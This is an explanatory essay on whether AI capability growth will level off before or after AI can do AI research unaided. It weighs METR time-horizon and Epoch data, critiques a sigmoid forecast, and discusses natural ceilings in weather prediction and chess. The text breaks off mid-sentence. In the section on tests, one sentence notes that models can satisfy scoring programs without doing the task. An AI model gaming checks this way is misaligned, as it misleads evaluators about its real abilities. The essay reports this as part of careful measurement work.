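# Whether AI progress will level off early or late

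## What a plateau is, and what early and late mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly for more than a decade. Current models write software, prove theorems and do parts of scientific research that needed a trained person a few years ago. Progress at this pace can't continue forever, because it uses chips, electricity, data and money, which are all finite. People who study AI disagree about when it will level off and how capable AI will be by then. Some expect it to level off soon, close to what AI can do now, while others expect that only after gains of many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with AI far ahead of human researchers. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a survey from Google DeepMind, that friction usually bends growth into an S-shape long before it approaches infinity, but that nobody knows where the bend will come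 for AI that does AI research.

A plateau is a lasting period in which a measured ability stops rising or almost stops. A flat year between two climbs doesn't count. The definition specifies a "measured" ability because an ability can keep growing after its test stops detecting the growth.

### Ceilings, slowdowns and halts

A curve can go flat because nothing more is possible, because more is possible but each step takes more resources than the last, or because something outside the technology stopped the work. People arguing about AI often shift from one of these explanations to another without saying so.

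A ceiling is a level that a given ability cannot pass, however much effort goes into it. Noughts and crosses has one, because a player who never loses cannot improve on that record. For intelligence in general, the ceiling is less clear. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study from Oxford University, Toby Ord (2026) lists ceilings at several heights. The highest are the limits of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not forecast every chaotic system. Lower ceilings come from the resources within reach, such as the single star in our solar system, and from the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and training data that lacks information on many subjects. An intelligence explosion might also stall below all of these because of some weakness in the AI that began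 it. Most of these ceilings hold only while something else stays fixed. For example, hardware not made of silicon would have a different limit from the best silicon chip. Anyone who claims that AI is close to its ceiling therefore needs to specify what they are holding constant.

In a slowdown, further progress is possible, but each step takes more resources. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, gives the example of a firm that spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3% more efficient. The research saves $300,000 a year, so it takes over 16 years to pay for itself. The firm could keep improving the process, but it has little reason to.

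The same thing can happen with effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Suppose that each step in some ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the one before. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which would allow one step a year. If it only doubled each year, a step would take more than three years, and a chart of the ability would look nearly flat even with no ceiling nearby. In standard economic models of research, diminishing returns can slow progress but, as Ord points out, can never stop it by themselves. He attributes this to the simple formulas that economists chose, not to any fact about research.

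A limit on the speed of progress is not a ceiling either. If every new generation of AI takes some minimum time to build, then in Ord's analysis progress stops accelerating but continues, in a straight line or as a steady exponential, depending on how much each generation adds.

A halt has a cause outside the technology. A government might forbid large training runs, the leading companies might agree to wait for one another, or a war might cut off the supply of chips. Ord mentions caps on the monthly gain in capability and compulsory pauses at set levels. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, treats a joint decision to pace or pause frontier AI as lengthening every forecast. A halt could last for decades and would then count as a plateau. It would still be poor evidence about what the technology can do, and progress could resume when the restriction or shortage ended.

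### The logistic curve

The usual mathematical picture of growth that ends in a plateau is the S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve: it starts like an exponential, slows around a midpoint and then flattens. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published its equation in 1838, for populations. With A for the ability and t for time, it reads

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

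The left side is the speed at which A rises. K is the height of the plateau, and k is the proportional growth rate at the start, when A is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost exactly 1, and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket and the speed of growth both fall towards zero. A slowdown across all of AI development would lower k. A temporary halt would set k to zero for a while without changing K.

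Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, k(1 − A/K). This rate is 90% of its initial value when A is a tenth of K, 50% at half of K, and 10% at nine tenths of K. The first tenth of an S-curve therefore looks like an exponential. A measure that doubled every four months at the outset would, at a tenth of K, be growing at a rate of one doubling every 4.4 months, and few measurements in AI are precise enough to show the difference. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* claims that the first half of the curve looks exactly like an exponential, which is too strong, since the growth rate halves over that stretch. The absolute gain per month is also misleading, because it keeps increasing until A reaches half of K, when the proportional rate has already fallen by half.

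With the same initial doubling time of four months, A takes about 13 months to grow from a tenth of K to half of it, and about 13 more to reach nine tenths, so its curve would go from no visible bend to nearly flat in a little over two years. Making K ten times higher delays the plateau by only about 13 months, because exponential growth covers an extra factor of ten in that time.

Real progress may not follow this equation. An invention can raise K and start a new S-curve, and AI that speeds up its own development would raise k as it progressed, which calls for other equations. Researchers also disagree about whether the published data already show a bend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), for example, builds a model from sigmoid components, and growth in that model is exponential at first and then levels off.

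### Early and late

A plateau is early if it arrives before AI systems can carry out AI research without human help, and late if it arrives only after they have passed that stage by a wide margin. This stage is the natural reference point because, until AI systems reach it, the supply of human researchers limits how much research gets done. After that, the research workforce consists of software and can grow with the number of chips and the efficiency of the programs. Forecasters have their own labels for roughly this point. Mowshowitz, for example, uses "SAR" for a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research and development.

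A plateau could also fall between early and late. AI might learn to do research unaided, improve somewhat further and then stall. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* treats this as a serious possibility and describes systems that are only modestly superhuman and find each further advance too hard.

As of November 2026 AI has not reached the reference point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success varies widely with the type of work. Agents succeed without help 79% of the time when monitoring a training run, but 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI says people are still central to the work. According to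 Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evaluation organisation METR found that capabilities at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (METR's range is about 1.3 to 3 times), with AI's own contribution probably accounting for most of the difference. That is a large effect if it holds up, but people are still involved in the research, so a plateau that began today would be an early one.

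The phrase "without human help" is stricter than "with most of the work done by AI", and the reason is Amdahl's law. The law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that is sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose an accountant needs ten hours to close the month's books, eight for copying figures and two for telephone calls. New software makes the copying ten times faster. The job now takes 2.8 hours, 0.8 for copying and two for calls, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the copying took no time, the calls would still take two hours, so the job can never become more than five times faster.

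A research laboratory where people still do a fifth of the work at their old pace faces the same fivefold limit on its speedup, however fast its AI becomes. The limit disappears only when the human share falls to zero. Amdahl's law simplifies by assuming a fixed set of tasks, whereas a laboratory can shift toward work that AI has sped up. Even so, automating the last few tasks can matter more than automating all the earlier ones.

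"Late" can also mean late on the calendar, which is different from high on the capability scale. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows a thousandfold in a little over three years. If it doubles every two years, the same gain takes twenty. A very high plateau could therefore arrive within a few years, and a plateau in 2050 could be early in the capability sense if progress were slow and never reached unaided AI research. A forecast that AI progress will stop by 2030 therefore doesn't specify how capable AI will be by then. Ord similarly observes that the most explosive growth models will probably stop fitting reality sooner than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level.

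### The scales on which a plateau could appear

The simplest measure of an AI system is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. A score cannot go above 100%, so every benchmark curve must flatten if models keep improving. When the best systems score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer shows improvement. On a chart, this looks just like a plateau, even if the models are still getting better.

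METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The headline version uses a rate of 50%, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives one for 80%. The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but measuring longer horizons requires someone to write longer tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the set of tasks was nearly saturated, and a slowdown could go undetected within a range that wide. METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are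 improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

The research group Epoch AI compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The index can keep rising after any single benchmark has saturated, provided that harder ones replace it. Unlike all of these measures, effective compute measures what goes into AI systems, not what they can do. Genewein and colleagues reach their estimate of tenfold growth a year by multiplying three annual factors (1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for better algorithms) and rounding the result, 11.25, down to 10.

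The same progress can have very different shapes on different scales. Chess programs have gained Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength, at a roughly steady rate. Ord notes that because Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, those odds have grown exponentially. He also compares reliability with the average time between failures. Cutting mistakes from one step in a hundred to one in a thousand raises reliability from 99% to 99.9%, which is barely visible on a chart, but it makes the time between failures ten times as long. Ord regards METR's time horizon as somewhat like the time between failures. Even a system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable only at the kinds of task in the test, and it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

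Curves also differ because they track different abilities. OpenAI has published figures for how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while later phases of training greatly improved the finished models. The measure began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the sample of text was small. If the figures are right, anyone following only this measure in 2025 would have seen a plateau, even though AI as a whole was still improving and pretraining would soon improve again.

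Critics of the time horizon make the opposite complaint, that it rises faster than useful ability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos looks startling at 50% success but less so at 80%, and that the model is close to the existing trend on the ECI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends suggest.

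METR's latest tests suggest a similar gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models can train against automatic checks in software, but such checks are mostly missing for designing good experiments. Ord thinks performance may plateau where these checks are missing, even if effective compute grew without limit.

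## Whether the measured trends are bending

Two of the longest-running public measures of AI progress, METR's time horizon and the ECI, began rising faster around 2024, and neither had clearly flattened by November 2026. This is only weak evidence against an early plateau, because the bend in an S-curve becomes visible late and METR has been running out of tasks that the newest models fail.

### Doubling times since 2019

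METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an even chance of completing. The series begins in 2019 with GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Over the whole series the horizon has doubled every 196 days, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found the same figure after moving to a larger set of tasks. Recent growth is faster. A chart by Dror Poleg, drawn from METR's results up to April 2026, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, puts it at about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together and about three months for 2025 alone. The horizon multiplies by 3.6 each year if it doubles every 196 days, by about seven if it doubles every 129 days, and by 16 if it doubles every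 three months.

The same essay finds that the ECI's growth rate roughly doubled in early 2024. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that people were saying at the time that pretraining had hit a wall. The ECI and the time horizon move closely together. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points go with one doubling of the horizon at 80% success, so a horizon that doubles every four months would correspond to a gain of about 15 ECI points a year.

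Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more formally on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and scored them mainly on how well they predicted the next six months. On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and one for all others. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

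None of the eight curves Epoch compared was an S-curve, so the comparison tested for acceleration, not for a distant ceiling. It is still relevant because a single logistic curve can only bend downwards on a logarithmic scale, and METR's series bent upwards.

Some of that upward bend may come from the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4 at about 4 minutes in March 2023 and that of o1,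 OpenAI's first reasoning model, at about 40 minutes in December 2024. AI therefore crossed the easy stretch in the same period that the trend seemed to speed up. Later models have kept up the pace on the harder stretch, whereas an approaching ceiling would have slowed them.

### A forecast of levelling off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, finds a bend in METR's own numbers. The paper dates from February 2026. It uses METR's results on 170 tasks for 15 models, each the best of its day, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which amounts to exponential growth, and reported an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the horizon itself:

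$$h = \gamma \cdot \sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x}$$

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, and γ is the height of the plateau. The estimated inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, is 6 June 2025. METR had tried the same kind of curve and reported an inflection far in the future.

This result depends a lot on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised the squared error in the horizon, so models with long horizons count far more than models with short ones. A 20% miss on GPT-5, whose horizon METR originally put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, counts nearly 17 million times as much as a 20% miss on GPT-2. The fitted curve therefore follows the last few models closely and is barely affected by earlier ones. On a linear scale, those last few models lie near a straight line, and so does the middle of an S-curve.

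The paper also offers an explanation for the bend. It splits ability into a base component, which comes from larger models and more data, and a reasoning component, which multiplies the base:

$$h = \gamma_1 \cdot h_{\text{base}} \cdot (1 + \gamma_2 \cdot h_{\text{reasoning}})$$

In the fit, each component follows its own logistic curve. The base component passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning component was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, growth looked exponential throughout because the reasoning component took over as the base component levelled off.

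Theorem 3.1 of the paper deals with a simplified version in which ability is the product of k logistic curves, with inflection points at equal distances α (at least 2):

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha)$$

For x below zero, before any component has started to level off, f grows like e^(kx). Between zero and the last inflection point, at x = kα, it behaves roughly like

$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

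The growth rate, found by differentiating the logarithm, is k − x/α, so it drops by one each time another component levels off. Once x passes kα, f stays between a quarter of its maximum and its maximum.

The plateau follows almost directly from the theorem's assumptions, since the product of a fixed number of factors, k, can't grow without limit if each factor has a ceiling. If inventors keep adding components, the last inflection point keeps moving later. Ge and colleagues accept this and leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely. The logarithm of every factor in the theorem also bends only downwards, so the product's doubling time can only get longer, whereas METR's doubling time got shorter. The version Ge and colleagues fitted to the data avoids this problem because the reasoning factor has the form "1 + …" and contributes nothing before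 o1.

The paper compares five fits by mean squared error, where lower is better. This is the squared gap between the fitted horizon and METR's estimate, averaged over the models.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 |
| Two components, sigmoid | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Two components, spline (a flexible curve) | 511.80 |
| Two components, exponential | 2874.67 |

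The single sigmoid scores best by a wide margin, but it is the only curve in the table that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising the quantity used for scoring. METR's line minimises error in the logarithm, and the two-component fits maximise the likelihood of the models' results on individual tasks. The spline has twelve adjustable coefficients and still does worse than METR's line, which has two parameters, so the ranking depends heavily on what each fit was optimised for. The table also scores every curve on the models used to fit it, so it can't show which one forecasts best. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and present plateauing as a plausible alternative, not as a finding. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still disclaims any rigorous forecast.

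### What later models did to the forecast

Ge and colleagues give no number for the plateau, but a logistic curve always reaches half its final height at its inflection point. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and GPT-5, from August, had one of 137 minutes. A logistic curve with its inflection point between them, in June 2025 at around two hours, has to level off at around four hours.

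Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025, had already passed that level, with a horizon that Cotra gives as about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, and even the low end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above four. METR then reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. These newer readings come from the larger task set, so the comparison is rough. But a change of tasks is unlikely to account for a factor of three or four, so the single sigmoid has failed as a forecast.

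The two-component model is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Extending METR's long-run trend from o3's 110-minute horizon gives a horizon of six to seven hours for April 2026, when Mythos appeared. Mythos's horizon was more than twice that, so both forecasts were too low.

The two forecasts diverge after July. In the two-component model, reasoning can at most double after its midpoint in June, so the overall horizon should grow by less than a factor of two from there unless the base is still rising. By a rough estimate, that puts the plateau below 16 hours, a level Mythos had apparently already reached. Naam cites an estimate by Todd that the most powerful models available in November 2026 can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that's right, the plateau didn't happen, but Todd inferred the figure from Anthropic's internal capability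 index, not from METR's tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update shows continued exponential growth for some abilities, which also counts against a general plateau. Mowshowitz sees an acceleration at Anthropic, but it is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included.

Ge and colleagues attribute the speed-up to reasoning models, and that explanation has held up better than their curve. Epoch gives the same explanation, so the disagreement is about how much further this kind of training can go. Reasoning models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. While this training took up a small share of a company's computing power, the company could multiply it cheaply. Once the share is large, it can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power.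 *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, with the doubling time returning to seven months. That would be a real slowdown, but growth would still be exponential, so it would not be a plateau.

One commenter on the essay thought the slowdown was already visible at 80% success, where the horizon had seemed to return to its older, slower slope after o3. Todd also placed Opus 4.6 on or slightly below the 80% trend, with a horizon of about an hour. But an apparent slowdown based on three or four models can disappear with the next release. Mythos then reached about four hours, by Naam's reading of METR's chart. That was short of the six hours Todd had named as the sign of an acceleration, but four times the horizon of a model released two months earlier.

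### Estimating a ceiling from the rise

METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its series because, with data from only the early part of the curve, small differences in the readings produce very different estimates of the plateau. The height of a ceiling has almost no effect on growth far below it, so if readings are accurate to about 20%, no one could detect a ceiling more than roughly five times the latest reading.

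The table below shows three imaginary series that all start at a horizon of four hours, with an initial doubling time of four months. One has a ceiling of 40 hours, one has a ceiling of 400 hours, and one has no ceiling.

| Months | Ceiling of 40 hours | Ceiling of 400 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 8 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 16 |
| 12 | 18.8 | 29.9 | 32 |
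| 16 | 25.6 | 55.7 | 64 |
| 20 | 31.2 | 97.7 | 128 |
| 24 | 35.1 | 157 | 256 |

After eight months the three horizons are 12.3, 15.5 and 16 hours, and METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6 would easily contain all of them. The bend in the first series becomes plain only around month 12, about a month before its midpoint, when it is 41% below the exponential and several good readings together would be enough to show the gap. A single reading as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6 could still miss it, since the bottom of that interval is 56% below the central estimate. The series with a ceiling of 400 hours is only 7% below the exponential at month 12, too small a gap for anyone to tell it from unlimited growth.

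The slogan that all exponentials turn into sigmoids doesn't help predict whether AI progress will level off early or late. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* calls it technically true but an annoying reply to a forecast. The essay's example of a classic sigmoid is the total number of cases in an epidemic, where the population of the affected area limits how many people can catch the disease for the first time. AI has no equivalent population limit, so a case for a low ceiling has to be based on what produces the progress, not on the shape of the chart.

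### Tests that run out of hard tasks

Estimating a model's horizon requires tasks that it solves and longer ones that it fails. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, the results don't set a clear upper limit on the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time. Most tasks behind METR's first horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and Todd reports that the longest task in the enlarged set takes 30 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 therefore extends much further above the estimate than below it. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

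When METR added Mythos in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose the next three models had true horizons of 20, 40 and 80 hours. METR could say with confidence only that each horizon was at least 16 hours, and a chart of those values would be flat even though the horizon doubled twice. METR's page had no such flat line, but it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as having no published horizon. METR also warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, so the lack of a measurement for a model is not evidence of a plateau.

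Faulty tasks can produce a false ceiling too. If three tasks in a hundred reject correct answers, even a flawless system will score only 97%. METR dropped some flawed tasks when it enlarged its task set, and it cites possibly broken tasks as one reason for not reporting a time horizon at 99% success. Other faults push scores up. A model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, so METR searches the runs for such cases and has several people check the ones it flags.

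Adding longer tasks raises the limit on the horizons METR can measure, but it also adds uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. METR prefers to time skilled people on each task, but for some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates. Newsroom America describes the tasks added in November as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones. The measured horizon will climb too fast if experts overestimate the times for the longest tasks, and will seem to level off if they underestimate them.

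### Plateaus that the tests would miss

Test scores can also keep rising while progress stalls in work that the tests leave out. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences from real work, which METR itself had pointed out. The tasks involve no interaction with other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few have penalties for mistakes. METR rated the longer tasks in its original study for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. Second Thoughts reports an average of 3.2 and no task above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

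Within that narrow range, METR's results were fairly consistent across tidy and messier tasks, and its follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different absolute levels. Both findings suggest that progress isn't confined to tidy programming problems. But METR also found that performance drops substantially when people judge a whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. The three measures on which Epoch found a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily verify answers and where companies have focused their reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

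Naam's comparison with real research is the strongest evidence of a gap between benchmark results and real work. He finds that AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after an adjustment in AI's favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the difference arises because METR measures task length by how long a skilled person new to the project would take, and an expert who knows the work can be up to ten times faster. That accounts for at most a tenfold difference, well short of the gap at either company.

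A constant gap, however large, would not be evidence of a plateau, since both curves could rise at the same speed. Naam also claims the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have on the benchmark trend. That is only a few months of data from one company, and the mix of work may have changed. If researchers hand over harder jobs as models improve, the success rate will understate the improvement. In any case, the internal figures are still rising, so they suggest slower progress in real research rather than a halt.

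The judgment tasks in METR's November update come closest to the kind of work where a plateau could go unnoticed. Models produced no useful evaluation designs and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A score of zero can hide improvement, as a score near 100% can, because a model could get much better at designing evaluations and still produce none that an expert would use. To show a plateau in judgment, researchers would need a test on which current models score in the middle and several generations of models fail to improve.

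## Why a single field can have a hard ceiling

AI could keep improving overall while one ability, such as forecasting rain or playing chess, levels off because there is nothing more to gain in that subject. Claims that coding or biology has a ceiling rely on this possibility. Knowing what would cause the ceiling makes these claims easier to judge, because some causes are permanent and others disappear when someone builds a better instrument.

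### What more intelligence can't fix

Sometimes a program has already found the best possible answer. Once one program has found the shortest route between two towns on a given road map, a better program can find the same route faster but can't find a shorter one.

In other fields the outcome is partly random. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and everyone knows it. The best way to guess single tosses is to say heads every time, and that guess is wrong 30% of the time. Forecasters who give probabilities face a similar floor. One common score counts heads as 1 and tails as 0, and takes the squared gap between forecast and outcome. For a forecaster who always gives heads a probability q, the average score is

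$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = 0.21 + (q-0.7)^2$$

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and forecasts of heads are graded by their average squared error, so lower scores are better. Over many flips, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, a forecast of 60% scores 0.22, and the correct forecast of 70% scores 0.21. Statisticians call the remaining 0.21 irreducible error, because it comes from the randomness of the coin and no forecaster who knows only the bias can remove it. Scores would therefore level off at 0.21 as forecasters improved, and anyone who assumed the target was zero would overestimate how much improvement was left.

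Missing information can also stop progress. A doctor can't work out a patient's blood type by thinking harder, because someone has to do the test. Genewein and colleagues add that experiments on organisms, economies or the weather have to run in real time unless a computer can simulate them accurately enough.

Some problems have an exact answer that takes too much computation to find. If the only way to open a lock is to try every combination of binary digits, each extra digit doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more digits in the same time.

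Finally, there may be no way to check whether one answer is better than another. Developers then can't train a model towards the better answer, and users can't pick it out. METR's tests on philosophical arguments come close to this problem, since the only available standard is what people think of the arguments.

### Weather and the two-week limit

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and a computer model then calculates how that state changes in small time steps. The estimate is always slightly wrong, and the atmosphere is chaotic, so the error grows. According to *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024), the error stops growing after about two weeks, when the forecast is no better than the average weather for the season.

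Chaos of this kind doesn't produce a ceiling by itself. If errors doubled every five days at every size, each halving of the initial error would make the forecast useful for five more days, and good enough instruments could extend forecasts indefinitely.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason why weather forecasts can't be extended indefinitely. Small errors grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in the starting estimate extends the forecast by less than the one before. If, for example, the first halving of the starting error added five days, the second two and a half, and so on, even infinitely many halvings would add only ten days in total.

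*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes the physical process by which tiny errors eventually alter weather systems across the planet. The errors first grow in areas of thunderstorms and heavy rain, where they completely change the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. They then spread outwards and settle into the larger circulation.

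The two-week figure predates Lorenz's argument. It comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated it from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled in about five days. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, a history of this work, calls the limit a reasonable extrapolation from early models, not fundamental physics. Lorenz suggested "perhaps three weeks" and warned that he couldn't rigorously defend his assumptions. In later simulations with more realistic physics, the limit was about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

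Vonich and Hakim (2025), two atmospheric scientists at the University of Washington, used AI to argue for a much later limit on weather prediction in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from decades of past weather, from the standard reconstruction of the weather on a past date. They then compared the forecast with what happened, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and repeated the process many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% every time. For 61 of those times, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. The resulting forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept detectable skill for 33.

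Nobody could use this method for a real forecast, because it requires knowing next month's weather. Vonich and Hakim meant it to prove that good starting states exist. They argue that if some plausible starting state leads to an accurate forecast a month ahead, small-scale errors can't destroy all large-scale predictability within two weeks.

The argument fails if the adjusted starting states partly cancel out GraphCast's own mistakes, and there is good evidence that they do. At four days the adjustments cut GraphCast's error by 62%, but when Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by only 21%. In their follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they also tried leaving the starting state alone and adjusting GraphCast itself for each date. That cut the error over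 ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state, so a close fit doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong to begin with.

Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast as well as GraphCast's. With this check, the adjusted starting states cut GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%. They now say that their earlier 30-day result is uncertain evidence about the atmosphere, because they can't tell how much of the adjustment was real correction and how much was overfitting (matching one particular record too closely).

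Selz and Craig separately question whether AI models are the right tool for finding the limit. They ran six of them, along with a conventional physics-based model, from starting states that differed by tiny amounts. In the conventional model, reducing the initial error could not extend forecasts beyond about 12 to 13 days, by a fairly strict standard of usefulness. None of the AI models reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way, and some implied that forecasts could extend indefinitely. GraphCast's forecast range did level off at about 15 days, but because of numerical noise in the computation. The test covered a single date in June 2021, but it shows that GraphCast lacks the mechanism that is supposed to set the limit.

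Vonich and Hakim's answer to this kind of objection was that they compared their forecasts with the real atmosphere, not with another run of the same model. That answer depends on the fit being genuine, and their own follow-up has weakened the case that it was. The evidence still favours a ceiling on day-by-day forecasts, probably between two and three weeks, but no one has located it precisely.

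The butterfly effect does not yet dominate weather forecasts. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that it will do so only once the initial error falls to about a tenth of today's. Until then, better observations should lengthen forecasts at a steady rate, and if forecasts stopped improving tomorrow, the cause would probably be something else.

### Chess and the shrinking rating gap

Chess programs passed the best humans long ago and kept improving. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess program that trained itself, lists Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, at an Elo rating of 2853 and estimates the best programs at more than 3200. A player rated 350 points higher than an opponent is expected to win about 88% of their games, counting each draw as half a win.

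The size of programs' lead over people is uncertain because the two seldom play rated games against each other. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) notes that Elo ratings from different groups of players aren't directly comparable, even though they share a unit. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), for instance, rates Stockfish 8 at about 3150, although it came out after 2015 and was among the best programs available. Programs are clearly far ahead, but the ratings don't show whether the lead is 300 points or much more.

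As players get stronger, they draw more often. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the share of draws at up to 65–75% among elite humans and 95% among top programs. Draws reduce the rating gap that one player can open up over another. If a share d of the games ends in draws and the stronger player wins all the others, that player scores S = 1 − d/2, and the Elo gap that corresponds to this score is

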